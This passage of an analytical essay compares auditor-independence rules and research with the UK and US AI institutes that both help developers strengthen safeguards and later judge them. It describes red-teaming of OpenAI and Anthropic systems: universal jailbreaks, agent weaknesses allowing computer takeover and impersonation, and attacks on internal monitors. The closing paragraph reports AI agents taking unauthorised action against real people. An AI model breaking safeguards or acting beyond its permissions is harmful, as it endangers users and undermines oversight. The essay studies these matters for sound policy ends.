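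The wait can be much longer than a year, because the firm must complete one whole annual audit after the person's last involvement. In the SEC's example, an auditor last works on a company's audit on 24 March 2003, shortly after a new audit period has begun. If that person joins the company in a senior financial role before 11 March 2005, the firm loses its independence. The Independence Standards Board, an earlier standard-setting body, had let firms avoid a fixed gap if they took steps that effectively eliminated the risk, but Congress chose a fixed period, which outsiders can check against a calendar.

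### The European cap and the British separation

The European Union limits both what other work an auditor may do for a client and how much it may earn from that work. Its 2014 audit regulation, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers, bans a list of services that overlaps heavily with the American one. It also caps the fees for permitted non-audit services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron had paid a steady $25 million a year for its audit, the cap would have been $17.5 million, below the $27 million it paid Andersen for other work.

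Such a cap makes auditors less dependent on consulting fees, but it doesn't stop them from reviewing their own work when those fees stay under the limit. An AI institute that charged nothing would satisfy the cap no matter how closely it worked with a developer.

In 2020, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest accounting firms to separate their audit practices from their other businesses by June 2024. Each audit practice remains part of its firm, but it reports its own financial results and is overseen by a board with independent members. The profits shared among audit partners should not persistently exceed what the audit practice earns, so that consulting does not subsidise auditors' pay. The regulator introduced this internal separation in addition to the limits on services. It makes audit partners less beholden to their consulting colleagues,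 although the firm as a whole can still gain or lose from its relationship with a client.

### Changes to the American rules since 2020

In October 2020 the SEC loosened its rules on who counts as an audit client and how far back an auditor must have been independent, but it did not remove any service from the prohibited list. An accounting firm may audit one company owned by a private equity fund and advise another. The second company generally no longer counts as part of the audit client unless both companies are financially material to the fund. When an American company first registers with the SEC, the SEC's independence rules now reach back one year instead of up to three. A firm that designed the company's accounting system two years earlier can therefore more easily become its auditor, if it met the other independence standards that applied at the time. The SEC also permitted auditors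 to have some further loans from lenders they audit, such as certain student loans.

The next month, the PCAOB moved to bring its own rules into line, as the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2020) records. Pension funds, consumer groups and large accounting firms sent comments.

The next review began in December 2025, when Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said that his office was starting to explore whether the independence framework needed updating (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, 2025). He mentioned the use of AI in financial reporting and private equity investment in accounting firms. Private equity investment is a fairly direct case of mutual interest, because a fund that owns part of an accounting firm may also own companies that the firm audits.

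By May 2026 Hohl was suggesting that the PCAOB might do without independence rules of its own, telling a conference that "they don't need their own rules" (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026). The PCAOB had adopted the professional body's standards as a temporary measure more than twenty years earlier, and some of them now conflict with newer versions. Press reports described the review as a plan to weaken the rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that Hohl denied this in June and said he wanted to know whether the rules were still clear and effective.

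In July he set out three steps, which are summarised in *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a group that speaks for the audit industry. SEC staff would update their published answers to common questions, the SEC would work with the PCAOB to align their rules, and the SEC might then revisit its own. It would not propose a new rule before 2027. The SEC could change how it defines the banned services, but only Congress can remove a service from the Act's list.

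In a May 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the PCAOB to look at auditor independence in firms with private equity owners, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's newsletter, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). In June, the PCAOB asked the public what standards it should work on next, and the CAQ supported a project on independence.

The PCAOB's most concrete change in 2026 was to its standard on accounting firms' quality control, which includes checking that staff are independent. The 2024 version required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to bring an outsider into their oversight of quality. The PCAOB concluded that this was harder and more expensive than it had expected and voted unanimously to drop it, as Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard*. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November 2026, according to its *Public Company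 Accounting Oversight Board Rulemaking*. A new ethics standard comes into force on 15 December, although the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards (Amended)* keeps some of the professional body's ethics rulings as they stood in April 2003.

Hohl's best argument for a review came from a company's audit committee, which had complained to him that the independence rules left the company with no choice of auditor. According to Ho, Hohl agreed that large multinationals can realistically use only the biggest firms. If one of these firms audits a company and the others sell it services that auditors may not provide to their clients, the company must end some of that other work before it can change auditors. The bans work best where there are many qualified firms, and even the market for large audits has very few.

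## Whether advisory work biases auditors

Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested premise 1, that advisory work biases an assessor or makes the assessor look biased. In experiments, auditors tend to favour whoever hired them. The American bans rest on the narrower claim that selling other services to a client makes the audit worse. Comparisons of many companies give that claim much weaker support.

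### Bias without bribery

Economists have usually modelled a compromised auditor as someone who decides to collude with management. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most auditors who favour a client sincerely believe they are being fair. They call the gradual process that produces this bias "moral seduction".

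The bias comes from ordinary habits of thought. People are more critical of evidence against a conclusion they want than of evidence for it. An auditor who hopes to approve a client's sales figure may therefore question the one contract that contradicts it and barely check ten that support it. Auditors also usually accept or reject management's figures rather than produce their own, and experiments have found that people are readier to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

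Small concessions can then grow. In the first year the auditor lets a client use an accounting method at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the first two mistakes, and by the fourth the auditor and the client are hiding it together. Moore and colleagues suggest that this sequence partly explains Enron, but it fits Andersen's repeated approvals of Waste Management's accounts better.

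If auditors are biased without realizing it, the threat of punishment will deter them less than one might expect, because people who think they are honest do not expect to be punished. There will also rarely be a memo that proves the bias. The accounting industry objected that nobody had identified an audit tainted by consulting. Moore and colleagues reply that proving this for one audit is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. That is a good answer about individual audits, but researchers established that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, and a similar comparison of audit clients ought to reveal a bias if it is at all large.

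### Experiments on judgement

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases that had no clear answer under the accounting rules. One case was about whether a company should count some spending as a cost at once or spread it over several years. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its outside auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in the company. They then decided whether the company's proposed accounting complied with the rules.

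Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 4% of such experiments. The company's auditors also chose more favourable figures when asked what the right accounting would be, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An effect of eight percentage points is modest, but the auditors had little reason to favour anyone, since the client was imaginary and could not reward them. They were probably also trying to avoid bias, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction.

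This experiment varied who hired the auditor and did not involve consulting. Two other experiments in the same article more closely resembled advising a client and then assessing it, although the participants were members of the public, not auditors. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with one person playing the buyer of a company, one playing the seller, and one advising each of them. The advisers first reviewed their client's valuation and recommended a price. They then gave their own valuation, which neither side would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

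In the first of these two experiments, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although they would have earned more by being impartial. They knew that their roles had influenced them, but they estimated that this had moved the two groups' valuations only about $1 million apart, when the real gap was almost $8 million.

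The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client for further business, much like an accounting firm that hopes to sell consulting. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. In the other experiment, every adviser had a fixed fee, and meeting the client made no significant difference. Advising one side seemed to be enough to bias the advisers.

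If that holds outside the laboratory, working for free does not make an adviser impartial. But the study had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, too few to rule out a moderate effect of money. The advisers were also openly partisan, because their job was to help one side in a negotiation. Someone who advises a company on its inventory system has no opponent to beat and may find it easier to be objective about the result.

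### Signs of bias in real accounts

In 2001 the SEC began to require fee disclosures, which let researchers look for bias in actual audits. They cannot observe an auditor's judgement, so they look for signs of leniency in the accounts.

One such sign is a large discretionary accrual. Accruals are the adjustments that make a company's profit differ from the cash it receives, because accountants record sales before customers pay and estimate costs such as unpaid debts. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's accruals and call the unexplained remainder discretionary, on the theory that managers chose it. If a company writes off $2 million of doubtful debts when the model predicts $5 million, the extra $3 million of profit counts as a discretionary accrual. Another sign is a profit that just reaches stock analysts' forecast, since managers who are slightly short may be tempted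 to adjust the accounts to make up the difference.

In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found both signs of earnings management more often at companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit work, and less often at companies that paid higher audit fees. The sample was 3,074 non-financial companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. An earlier version of the study, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002), used company filings from between February and June 2001, the first to include the fees. It also found no link between non-audit fees and meeting other profit targets.

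The main challenge came a year later, when *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) adjusted the accruals for each company's performance. A company that is growing or shrinking fast has unusual accruals for ordinary business reasons, and may buy more advice for the same reasons. The adjustment changed the results for accruals, and the paper found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. The original study had also measured the absolute size of accruals, which counts those that lower profit along with those that raise it. Accruals that lower profit can come from managers hiding profit in a good year to use later, or from an auditor insisting on cautious estimates.

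An auditor with substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year must say so in the audit report by issuing a going-concern opinion. These opinions can scare off lenders and customers, so an auditor who wants to please management has a reason not to issue one. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions, even after allowing for fees and opinions possibly influencing each other. They thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed whatever they could gain from leniency.

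Later work mostly agrees. *Audit Fees, Nonaudit Fees, and Auditor Reporting on Stressed Companies* found that distressed companies with higher audit fees were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, but non-audit fees made no significant difference. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* found no significant link among 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. These studies are less reassuring about audits in general than about going-concern opinions, because an auditor who gives no warning shortly before a bankruptcy faces scrutiny, and a company about to fail has little future consulting to offer.

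Restatements are firmer evidence of a bad audit, because the company has admitted that its accounts were wrong. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that restated their accounts for the years 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not, using a breakdown of fees that was not publicly disclosed. They found no significant sign that companies restated more often if they bought information systems or internal audit work from their auditor, although Congress had since banned auditors from selling either service to audit clients. Restatements were less common among companies that paid their auditor more for tax services and more common among those that paid more for miscellaneous other services.

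The study's findings are mixed enough for both sides to use, though Palmrose might have been expected to favour the accounting firms, having earlier co-written an attack on the SEC's rule. Moore and colleagues list the study as evidence that consulting fees biased auditors, while many accountants cite it as evidence that they did not.

More recent research has looked for harm that does not depend on pleasing a particular client. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, found that audits were worse at offices that put more emphasis on selling other services, even for clients that bought few of them. A partner who is busy building a consulting business may pay less attention to audits. Rules based on an auditor's ties to individual clients would not address this, but Britain's separation of audit practices might help.

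### Why fee data cannot settle the question

Companies choose how much to buy from their auditor, and the reasons for that choice may also affect their accounts. Suppose that 100 companies are taking over rivals and another 100 are stable. Takeovers complicate the accounts, so 10% of the first group later have to correct theirs, compared with 2% of the second. Eighty companies in the first group buy consulting from their auditor, but only 20 in the second do. Even if the consulting is harmless, about 8% of the companies that buy it will have to make corrections, compared with about 4% of those that don't.

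If well-run companies buy the most advice, researchers could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real bias in the averages. They adjust for differences such as size and growth, but only for those they can measure, and the dispute over accruals shows how much the answer can depend on one adjustment.

An average can also conceal a bias that affects only a few companies. Kang, Hwang and Hur found in *Non-audit Services and Auditor Independence Depending on Client Performance* that higher non-audit fees in South Korea were associated with less independent auditing only at poorly performing companies. Such companies have the most to hide, so they may buy services partly to win the auditor over. The researchers concluded that an unconditional ban was unnecessary, though a regulator might reply that it cannot easily predict which clients will get into trouble.

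Fees are also a particularly poor measure of self-review, which depends on what the auditor did, not the price. The research therefore provides more evidence about dependence than about self-review.

Since 2003, the services that regulators considered most dangerous have largely disappeared from American data, so newer studies mostly test the services that remain legal. Europe's cap on non-audit fees offers a better comparison in one respect, because it forced some companies to buy fewer of these services. But the same regulation generally made companies change auditors after ten years, so if audits improved afterwards, it would be hard to tell which rule was responsible.

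Shipman (2014), in *Do Non-Audit Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, observed that the failure to find a link between fees and compromised audits contradicts regulators' long-held fears. The regulators may be wrong, or the measures may be too crude to detect a real effect. The existing studies make it unlikely that consulting fees have a large, general effect, but they can't rule out a smaller effect or one that appears only in difficult cases.

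### The claim that advice improves audits

Accounting firms have long argued that advising a client improves the audit. If an auditor's colleagues handle a company's taxes, the auditor can learn about a loss-making foreign subsidiary or a disputed deduction before the audit begins. Economists call this knowledge spillover. Enron's directors held a similar belief about Andersen's "integrated audit".

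The best evidence that advisory work can help auditors comes from tax work. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found a link between higher tax fees and fewer restatements, as one would expect if tax advisers pass useful knowledge to auditors. But this result has the same weakness as the evidence for bias, since a company that pays for careful tax advice may also keep careful accounts.

Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found support for both sides in Australia. Auditors who received higher non-audit fees issued fewer going-concern opinions, as regulators would fear. But they also less often made the mistake of warning about a company that survived or failing to warn about one that collapsed. Geiger and colleagues took this to mean that the extra work had improved the auditors' judgement. A fall in total mistakes doesn't prove this, however, because most companies that receive a going-concern opinion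 survive the following year. Auditors who issue fewer warnings will therefore raise fewer false alarms even if they know no more about their clients.

Advisory work could make auditors both better informed and more lenient. These effects might roughly cancel out, which would explain why so many studies find no effect. In that case, even when separating advisers from auditors removes the bias, it also removes the knowledge that auditors gain from advising.

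### Did Congress ignore the evidence?

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano counted 25 studies of non-audit services and concluded that 19 of them, including those with the most sophisticated methods, suggested that Congress had banned something harmless. She argued that Congress had acted hastily during a scandal and adopted ideas that reformers were already promoting. She wanted companies to be able to opt out of such rules.

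Similar complaints were still being made in 2025, when Cunningham, in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), told a House subcommittee that Congress had passed the Act "at speed" in "the public panic after Enron". He objected mainly to the cost of auditing companies' internal controls. He accepted that the manipulation of profits appeared to decline in the Act's first years, but this is weak evidence of the consulting ban's effect, because the Act also made executives vouch for the accounts and strengthened audit committees. Cunningham also noted that the new audits of internal controls brought in enough to replace the consulting revenue that accounting firms had lost. If so, the ban may have reduced self-review without making auditors much less dependent on their clients' money.

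Robert Prentice and David Spence replied to Romano in 2007 that the research as a whole, including the psychology of biased judgement, supported Congress much more than she had claimed. Counting studies also has an obvious weakness. A study may find no effect because none exists or because it could not detect one, and 19 studies that rely on similar crude measures may all miss an effect for the same reason.

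Another reply is that reform should not wait for complete evidence. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) argued this in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, against Nelson, who wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. They argued that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Their position is reasonable if reform is cheap, but it does not answer Romano's point about what the studies had found. Her criticism rebuts the claim that research had proved the need for a ban, but it does not show that the ban did harm.

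### The Gujarat experiment

Some critics think that consulting is not the auditor's main conflict of interest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* emphasised that companies pay their own auditors and can fire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for a random half of a group of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nobody has run a similar experiment on America's listed companies.

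Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution, recommended ways to control it and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the licences of dishonest auditors. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

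The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
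- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

At the plants that stayed under the old system, auditors reported that 93% met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of re-checks were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

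Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Auditors still recorded suspiciously many readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest incentive to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The estimated reduction depends partly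 on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this change mattered on its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Moore and colleagues recommend making American companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, but Gujarat already had such a rule, with a three-year limit, and false reporting was still widespread.

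The experiment tests who appoints and pays the auditor, and whether anyone checks the results. It does not test consulting, because auditors under both systems gave the plants recommendations. It is therefore better evidence for having the state assign auditors to AI developers than for stopping assessors from giving advice. If anything, it suggests that assessors can keep recommending improvements and still report much more honestly if the assessed party cannot choose them and someone re-checks their work. But these auditors were often inventing readings to save money, and incentives that stop deliberate fabrication may be less effective against a bias that assessors do not notice in themselves.

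### Bias in fact and in appearance

Evidence that consulting damages auditors' independence in appearance is older and more consistent than evidence that it damages their independence in fact. Moore and colleagues cite six studies from 1981 to 1995 in which people considered an auditor less independent when they knew that the auditor also did consulting for the client. The SEC began requiring companies to disclose substantial non-audit services in 1978 but dropped the requirement in 1982 because it thought the information was of little use to investors.

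When disclosure returned in 2001, some investors seem to have used it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, shares in companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than others on the day the companies published the fees. The researchers called this "modest evidence", and Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results when they repeated the test. *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, which reviews forty years of research, finds no "smoking gun" linking these services to failed audits, but concludes that the services can harm the appearance of independence and that companies paying large non-audit fees have significantly lower share prices.

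A lower share price does not prove that the audit was biased. Investors may be too suspicious, or they may take heavy spending on consultants as a sign of trouble in the business. But shareholders still lose money, so the appearance of bias can do harm even when the audit is sound.

On independence in fact, the laboratory evidence supports a general tendency to favour one's own side, and the Gujarat evidence shows how badly auditors can behave when the companies they assess choose and pay them. Neither isolates the effect of advisory work on a real audit, and most studies that try to isolate it find little effect. Someone applying premise 1 to AI institutes can therefore argue with some confidence that helping a developer will make an institute look less independent. To argue that it will distort the institute's findings, they would need evidence about the help institutes actually give and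 the assessments they publish.

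## How AI institutes help developers and what their reports claim

OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with AISI and CAISI in two posts on 12 September 2025, which provide most of the public detail about how AI institutes help developers. Both institutes then published short statements referring readers to those posts. All four organisations had reason to present the work as a success, so the posts are better evidence of what the institutes did than of how much safer the products became. Premise 2, which likens the institutes' help to consulting, depends mostly on what they did.

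### The work with OpenAI

In July 2025, CAISI began looking for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI was already measuring what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological threats. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand its architecture, and they attacked it after its release.

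CAISI found two new weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI thought at first that nobody could exploit them, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI did not mention any retest by CAISI.

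From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with in-depth access to the company's systems. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off particular protections during testing so that AISI could examine the others separately.

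The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked the new version, so AISI retested at least some of the fixes. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, the automated filters that recognise prohibited content. OpenAI did not say how many of the reported weaknesses it had fixed.

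AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer almost any prohibited request. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. Unlike a real attacker, AISI knew how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts. Even so, AISI was judging safeguards it had helped to improve, and OpenAI, their developer, published the favourable judgement.

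### The work with Anthropic

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that spots and blocks jailbreaks. They tested it with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also received models with protection ranging from none to full, design documents, records of known weaknesses and the detailed content rules. They could see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a failed attempt had come. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

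Anthropic described five kinds of findings without giving a total. It patched some weaknesses and improved its filters in response to others. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard instead of fixing a single weakness, and it was still using the most recent universal jailbreak to make improvements. The institutes tested successive versions, so they must have encountered many of the repairs, but Anthropic did not report a retest of any particular fix. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity work with the two companies had revealed "dozens" of weaknesses.

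Besides describing weaknesses in Anthropic's filters, the institutes commented on what evidence the company should require, how it should monitor a model in use and how quickly it could respond to trouble. They also pointed out where Anthropic might need more evidence for its threat models, which describe who might misuse Claude and how. Such advice is closer to consulting than a list of faults is, because it helps a company make its own case that a product is safe.

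### Degrees of help

"Help" covers activities that the audit rules treat very differently. The table below orders them by how much of the work on a safeguard the institute does, and gives the public evidence for each.

| Degree of help | What the institute does | Public evidence for AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Tests how well a safeguard resists attack | Clear, for several developers |
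| Reporting a weakness | Tells the developer how an attack succeeded | Clear: two weaknesses from CAISI and more than a dozen reports from AISI to OpenAI alone |
| Suggesting a fix | Proposes a change that the developer may make or reject | Likely, but nobody has published a particular suggestion |
| Designing a fix jointly | Works out the new safeguard with the developer's engineers | None that is clear |
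| Running it | Operates the safeguard for the developer | None |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has extended the first kind of work to more companies and systems since 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing, and in July it described attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally.

The evidence that institutes suggest fixes depends mostly on how statements about their work are worded. In 2024, when the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST said it planned to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". Beaumont wrote that AISI had "helped fix" critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI mentioned direct collaboration between technical teams to understand and address specific issues. Each of these phrases could describe an institute that only explains a fault or one that also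 suggests how to repair it. When the companies describe repairs, they credit their own engineers.

Outside the AI institutes, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has helped a developer design a safeguard. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier against nuclear misuse that the company built with the agency and runs on conversations with Claude. If the agency later published a verdict on the classifier, it would be in much the same position as an auditor who had designed a client's inventory system. AISI or CAISI could end up in that position too, but neither has publicly described building a safeguard with a developer.

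Audit law lets an auditor recommend a control but not design it, so it would allow everything the institutes have clearly done to particular safeguards. This weakens premise 2 but doesn't defeat it, because a recommendation can amount to a design if the client cannot judge it. OpenAI and Anthropic employ engineers who can easily reject a bad suggestion about a filter's software. They are less able to reject advice about which biological questions are dangerous, especially if it rests on secret information. The institutes' help therefore most resembles forbidden consulting on national security matters, where the government also has the most to offer.

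Some help concerns no particular safeguard, so it does not fit on the scale. For example, AISI publishes work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 it released an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A developer could follow the example and later show AISI an argument that AISI had outlined. That seems a mild form of self-review, since the example is public and any company can use it.

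AISI also does joint research with the companies it tests. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to study how small amounts of corrupted training data can affect a model, and it agreed with Google DeepMind to share data and publish together. Under the audit rules, this would be a question of mutual interest, because scientists who publish a paper with a company's staff have some stake in its reputation for good research, even if the company doesn't pay them.

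Advice on release decisions is harder to classify. AISI says its close collaborations with companies allow it to "support their safety-related decisions". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* similarly credits AISI's work with helping companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". Giving a company test results to inform its decision is ordinary assessment, but advising it to go ahead with a release would give AISI a stake in the outcome. Neither document makes clear how far AISI's support goes.

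### A verifier and a constructive partner

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its view of its roles in October 2024, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The paper says that outside evaluators provide "an independent source of verification" for companies' claims about capabilities and safety. It says they will often have legitimacy because of their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest", and that their work could support public confidence by removing real or perceived bias. The next benefit it lists is that evaluators improve safety "by acting as a constructive partner to frontier AI developers", for example when a developer strengthens its safeguards after feedback on specific attacks.

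A year later, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* repeated the pairing, describing the purpose of its safeguard work as "twofold": to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems.

AISI evidently considers informing government compatible with helping developers, and for much of its work it is. Ministers can learn from a successful attack that a safeguard is weak, and the developer can learn from the same attack what to repair. The two roles conflict when AISI judges the safeguard it helped repair. AISI says its assessments are credible because it has no conflict of interest, but an outsider could reasonably see its partnership with the developer as one.

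CAISI puts more weight on helping developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes a presidential instruction to collaborate with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks, and says that CAISI "has assisted American AI developers" for the past year. The document does not mention checking developers' claims.

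CAISI also assesses companies it has not been instructed to assist. In 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A reader who doubts CAISI's impartiality could also doubt such a comparison, although it is not obvious which side the result favors, since a model that is better at cyber attacks is also more dangerous.

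### An institute's report and an audit opinion

Auditors compare accounts with accounting principles that someone else wrote, and follow auditing standards that a regulator can enforce. AISI designs its own tests and revises them often, but it limits its freedom to adjust a test to suit the result. Before its staff receive a model, they write down their methods and the kinds of headline claims they expect to make, and senior researchers and outside advisers review the plan. Readers can learn from this that AISI followed its plan, but not what result would have been good enough.

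The amount of work behind a report can also vary widely. AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of testing, from automated checks that take a few days to attacks by experts that take several weeks. Raconteur, a British business publication, noted that institutes in different countries use different methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of a common standard between AISI and CAISI.

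American auditing standards require an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. AISI does not promise any particular level of confidence. *Early lessons* called the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already warned in the institute's founding document that evaluations might be unable to "assure that safeguards are effective".

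Testers can prove that a safeguard is breakable by breaking it, but if they try for three weeks and fail, they learn only that it withstood their attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its review of two years of testing that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A good result from AISI therefore means that a safeguard was hard to break, and outsiders have no agreed standard for how hard it should be.

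AISI's 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how this differs from an audit. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported.

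AISI's admission was much like an auditor's disclaimer, but it had no fixed meaning for outsiders, and OpenAI did not need AISI's approval to release the model. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and tests, OpenAI claimed its "strongest set of safeguards to date". That could well be true, since OpenAI was comparing them only with its own earlier safeguards, but AISI had not confirmed it.

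The company also made the final judgement about whether its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published later, concluded that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of three new models. In accounting terms, this is a statement by management, and no outside body has to give an opinion on it.

Auditors and AI institutes also differ in legal liability. Investors can sue an auditor over a false opinion, and the SEC can penalise it, as it did Andersen over Waste Management. An institute that wrongly praised a safeguard would lose credibility, but a victim of misuse would struggle to hold it liable because it had expressly declined to give an assurance. DeFond and colleagues thought that the threat of lawsuits helps to keep auditors strict. If they are right, institutes do not face one of the pressures that may have made consulting less harmful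 in auditing than regulators feared.

A public company must also file audited accounts every year, so investors notice if an opinion is missing. AISI, by contrast, decides what to publish. Its founding document committed it only to sharing findings "appropriately", and techUK (2024), a trade association, expected it to withhold detailed results and methods to prevent manipulation. This is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could prepare its model for them, and publishing an attack would help criminals.

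Selective publication still makes the reports harder to use. When Raconteur looked, AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had reported on 22 others without naming them. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It named more models in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

In September that year, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed an incident in its own testing in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These reports are good evidence that working with developers does not stop AISI from criticising their models or admitting its own failures, though they do not cover the results it kept private.

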